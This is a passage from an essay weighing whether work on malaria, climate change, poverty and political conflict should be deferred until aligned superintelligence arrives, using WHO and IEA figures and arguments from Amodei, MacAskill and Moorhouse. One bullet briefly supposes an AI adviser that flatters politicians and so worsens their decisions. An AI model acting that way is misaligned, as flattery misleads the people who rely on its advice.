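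The conclusion is that the next dollar or hour should go to alignment. Supporters rarely state premises 3 and 4, although the argument needs both.

The heads of AI companies have often asserted the second premise. UKTN (2025) quoted Hassabis as saying that AI's energy use would be "very small compared to the amount of savings" it brought. eWeek's *Google's Hassabis* quotes him as saying that AI's benefits for the climate alone will "far outweigh the energy costs", and as promising "radical abundance". In a 2024 essay quoted by Capital Brief, Altman wrote that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would "eventually become commonplace". Neither concluded that governments should stop cutting emissions in the meantime. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, came closer to that conclusion in October 2024, when he said that the world would miss its climate targets anyway and that he would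 rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

Dario Amodei gave a more careful reason for concentrating on the dangers in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects market forces to deliver many of AI's benefits whatever he does, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. This argument about marginal value works well for a cancer drug that rich patients will pay for, but it is much weaker for malaria, which mostly kills small children whose families can't pay enough to make a new drug profitable. Amodei himself says that bringing AI's benefits to poor countries will take a huge effort from charities, companies and governments.

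### What MacAskill and Moorhouse would not postpone

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept part of the deferral argument. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI did as much research as people, the total would rise sharply, and they expect a century of technological progress to follow within a decade. Some work done today would then have little lasting value. For instance, someone who searches for new drugs by hand would help only the patients treated before AI took over the search.

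"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" rejects the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on alignment, because technology would speed up much more than human decisions. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, and at ten times the pace it would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a far riskier choice.

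They give several reasons not to leave a problem to a future superintelligence.

- The danger may come before the help. A president or a company chief could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.
- The opportunity may close. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate.
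- The parties may agree only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. After one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.
- The help may be unusable without preparation. Civil servants who handle sensitive material often can't use the best models, and an AI adviser that flattered politicians would make their decisions worse.

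The paper's list is mainly about governing advanced AI and what it makes possible. Müller and Spielkamp complain that it omits environmental damage, including damage from data centres. But the same tests apply to older problems. Malaria will kill children before any superintelligence can help them, and planning for a power line needed in 2035 may have to start now. The paper's reasoning therefore implies that more problems should not be deferred than its examples suggest.

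One reader of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the paper assumes people can align a superintelligence, which nobody has established. If they can't, anyone who postponed other problems for an aligned AI to solve would not get the help they were waiting for.

### Returns to intelligence

Amodei offers a way to judge the second premise, which is to ask how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon. Economists would call this the marginal return to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gets a low marginal return from another pilot.

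He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things would still hold it back:

- the speed of the physical world, since cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is
- missing data, such as measurements that only a bigger particle accelerator could make
- systems too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead
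- human constraints, including laws, habits and people's right to refuse
- the laws of physics.

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. If thinking takes up a share s of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k).

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six for thinking and four for trials. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the total to just over four years, making development about 2.5 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would still need four years, unless it also found a way to shorten the trials.

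Amodei thinks it would. Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. Better laboratory models might also replace some tests on people. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

Mathematics is almost the ideal case for AI because thinking is nearly the whole job, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Biology is harder, and Amodei's main evidence there is two systems: AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, and AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins. AlphaFold is an impressive demonstration of what intelligence can do with good data, but it learned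 from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and a protein's shape is only an early step towards a medicine.

### Malaria

The World Health Organization's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), a summary of its annual malaria report, estimates that the disease killed 610,000 people in 2024. Governments and donors spent $3.9 billion fighting it that year, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025. The WHO also estimates that newer tools, including vaccines and nets treated with two insecticides, helped prevent a million deaths in 2024. Its *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) adds that 25 countries are introducing vaccines, which will protect ten million children a year.

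Recent national figures suggest that existing tools can substantially reduce malaria. Malawi's reported malaria cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the same months of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). The head of the national programme credited mosquito nets and public information campaigns. In Burkina Faso, reported malaria deaths fell by 44 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Rainfall and record-keeping also change from year to year, so the tools may not account for all of the decline in either country.

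A lack of knowledge also slows progress against malaria. Mosquitoes in 48 countries now resist pyrethroids, the standard insecticides for nets, and at least eight African countries have confirmed or suspected resistance to malaria drugs. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) lists resistance among the reasons for slow progress, along with climate change, shrinking donor funding and the limited reach of existing programmes. AI could plausibly help with resistance by finding new drugs and insecticides. Someone would still have to pay for them, although AI might make them cheaper to distribute.

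An invention could also make the shortage of money matter less. Amodei mentions vaccines that need only one dose, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a mosquito population until the population dies out. A few releases of mosquitoes might replace millions of treatments. But mosquitoes cross borders, and even if a superintelligence designed them, the people who live with them would have to agree to their release and the government would have to permit it. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government shut down Target Malaria, a research project that had released genetically modified mosquitoes there.

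### Climate change

AI currently adds to emissions, so Hassabis's claim about savings depends on both how much AI emits and how much it saves. The table's figures come from two publications by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation: *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) and the earlier *AI and climate change*. The world total used to calculate the first percentage is from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). The figures for data centres cover all their work, not just AI. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

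| | Year | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% of world electricity use |
| Electricity used by data centres | 2030 | 950 TWh | about 3% of world electricity use |
| CO₂ from that electricity | 2024 | 180 million tonnes | 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel |
| CO₂ from data centres | 2035 | 350 million tonnes | about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions |
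| CO₂ that existing uses of AI could save | 2035 | 1,400 million tonnes | about 5% of energy-related emissions |

The possible emissions savings come from measures such as finding methane leaks, adjusting heating in large buildings and choosing better routes for lorries. These savings are four times the projected emissions of data centres, so businesses would need to achieve only a quarter of them to offset those emissions. On these figures, Hassabis is probably right that AI can save more than it emits.

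Whether it will is less certain. The IEA says there is "no momentum" that would ensure companies adopt these measures widely, and energy companies name a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Savings can also cause new emissions, for instance if people switch from buses and trains to cheap self-driving cars. The electricity forecasts are also uncertain. The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but an agent or a video generator can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text query.

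Even full success would leave about 95 percent of energy-related emissions in place. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the IEA's conclusion that the savings would be "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change". The savings also wouldn't help everyone whom data centres affect, because a more efficient factory in one country doesn't replace the water that a data centre uses in another. Müller and Spielkamp point out that AI might reduce total energy use and still leave a problem with water.

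The IEA's estimate covers only existing uses of AI, whereas Hassabis and Altman are counting on inventions. A superintelligence might design a cheap fusion reactor or a cheap way to remove carbon from the air. Companies would still have to build the machines, and the AI industry's experience suggests this would be slow. Its largest companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and have the best AI in the world, yet they are waiting for grid connections, gas turbines, memory chips and planning permission.

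Climate policy also needs agreement about who pays, and an invention could help with that more than critics tend to admit. Solar panels became about 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, and many governments that would never have accepted a high carbon tax now allow solar farms because they save money. Amodei hopes AI will make cutting emissions so cheap that many of the objections disappear. That may happen, but in the meantime burning fuel emits about 35 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year. If a future machine could remove CO₂ for $100 a tonne, removing one year's emissions would cost $3.5 trillion, more than the world's total climate investment in 2025.

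### Poverty

Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can cure diseases. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a "dream scenario", poor countries' economies would grow by 20 percent a year, with half the growth coming from better economic decisions and half from new technology. After ten years, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would be about $12,400, close to China's level today. At 3 percent growth, it would be about $2,700.

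Amodei's precedent is the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, after their governments made a few good choices such as promoting exports. AI might help other governments make similarly good choices. But bad policy isn't always a mistake, since an official who takes bribes may know that corruption keeps the country poor. Amodei names corruption and weak institutions among the obstacles. Other countries may also be unable to follow the East Asian route, because it relied on low-paid factory workers and robots could undercut them.

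AI holds more promise as a source of skilled labour. A village clinic without a doctor could get good advice through a nurse's phone, and a school could give every child a tutor. These services would be valuable even if the government stayed as it was. But they wouldn't settle how to divide what people produce. The world's output is already more than $12,000 a year per person, so extreme poverty persists for reasons other than a shortage of total output.

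### Political conflict

Political conflicts usually persist for lack of agreement, and Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. Dictators can use it for propaganda and surveillance, and dissidents can use it to organise. Amodei wants democracies to gain a lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits, but this plan depends on governments behaving wisely.

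AI could help opponents find a deal they would both accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two governments could each give secret information to an AI negotiator, which would work out an agreement and then delete the information. That could prevent a war that neither side wanted, but it would do little to stop a government that wanted to conquer its neighbour and expected to win.

Better administration has similar limits. Amodei imagines an AI that helps people get every public benefit they are legally entitled to. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it could have reminded a parent about a missing signature, but parliament would still have had to change the rule that let the tax authority demand the full benefit back. Postponing questions of power until we have aligned AI may even be the wrong order, since MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only before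 anyone has a superintelligence.

### The cost of waiting ten years

Amodei thinks about half of AI's health benefits might reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving. If it arrived in 2030, as Patel expects, that would be between 2035 and 2040. Ten years is therefore not a pessimistic guess for the wait, and if malaria goes on killing 610,000 people a year, it will kill 6.1 million in that time.

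Deferral would cause only those of the 6.1 million deaths that the postponed money would have prevented, since some would happen whatever donors did. At $5,000 per life saved, postponing $1 billion a year for ten years would lead to two million preventable deaths. This price can't hold for unlimited sums, because closing the $5.4 billion gap in malaria funding would then save 1.08 million people a year, which is more than malaria kills.

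A supporter of deferral could reply that alignment research brings the cure closer. To save as many lives as $1 billion of health aid by preventing malaria deaths alone, the research would have to end malaria about four months sooner. If a superintelligence ended every cause of death, bringing it forward by a little over a day would be enough, since about 170,000 people die daily. But this argument favours faster AI development, and alignment researchers often want more time. Research that made AI safer by delaying it would count as a loss by this measure.

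Alignment research might instead make a good outcome more likely. In the earlier worked comparison, $1 billion lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, saving 830,000 lives on average. If it also raised the chance of an aligned superintelligence by one in 10,000, and that AI ended malaria ten years earlier than people otherwise would, the extra benefit would be 6.1 million malaria deaths × 1/10,000, or 610 lives. Preventing all deaths for ten years would add about 62,000. On these assumptions, the deferral argument adds little to the case for alignment, because nearly all the benefit still comes from preventing extinction.

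Measuring the promised benefits in years of life makes them look much larger, especially with Bostrom's figure of 1,400 extra years for everyone alive when superintelligence arrives. However, a child saved by a mosquito net this year would be alive then too. Anyone who believes in such long lives therefore has to value both the net and the research more highly.

The deferral argument is more persuasive for work that takes a long time to produce results. Someone who expects superintelligence in ten years has good reason to doubt a 20-year programme to develop a drug that AI might discover in a week. That reason doesn't apply to mosquito nets, which start saving lives within months. Expecting superintelligence soon is therefore a stronger reason to prefer faster kinds of help than to prioritise AI over malaria.

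### Funding both, and the charge of making excuses

Governments could close the gap in malaria funding without cutting alignment research. The gap is less than 1.5 percent of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025, and several times the $1.8 billion that the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. A donor with $5,000 has to choose between the two causes, but can compare them as they are, without assuming that solving one will eventually solve the other.

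Critics reply that governments could pay for both but don't, and that faith in future technology gives them an excuse. Müller and Spielkamp ask what happens if AI-designed fusion comes too late or isn't enough, and how much say this way of thinking leaves citizens and their governments. A country that put off land reform or a carbon tax until superintelligence arrived would also leave more of the decision to whoever owned the system. The third premise of the deferral argument depends on that owner being generous.

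Little evidence so far suggests that hopes for AI have caused governments to neglect malaria. The WHO blames recent disruption on cuts in official aid, and nobody seems to have shown that ministers made those cuts because they expected AI to cure the disease. Schmidt's remark is a real example of such reasoning about climate change, though governments were failing to cut emissions long before they could cite AI.

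A government that sincerely expects AI to make clean energy cheap can show it by now passing binding limits on its emissions in the 2030s. Meeting the limits will cost very little if the forecast is right, and if it is wrong, the country will have started building in time. A government that praises AI's promise but refuses any such commitment is probably using it as an excuse for delay.
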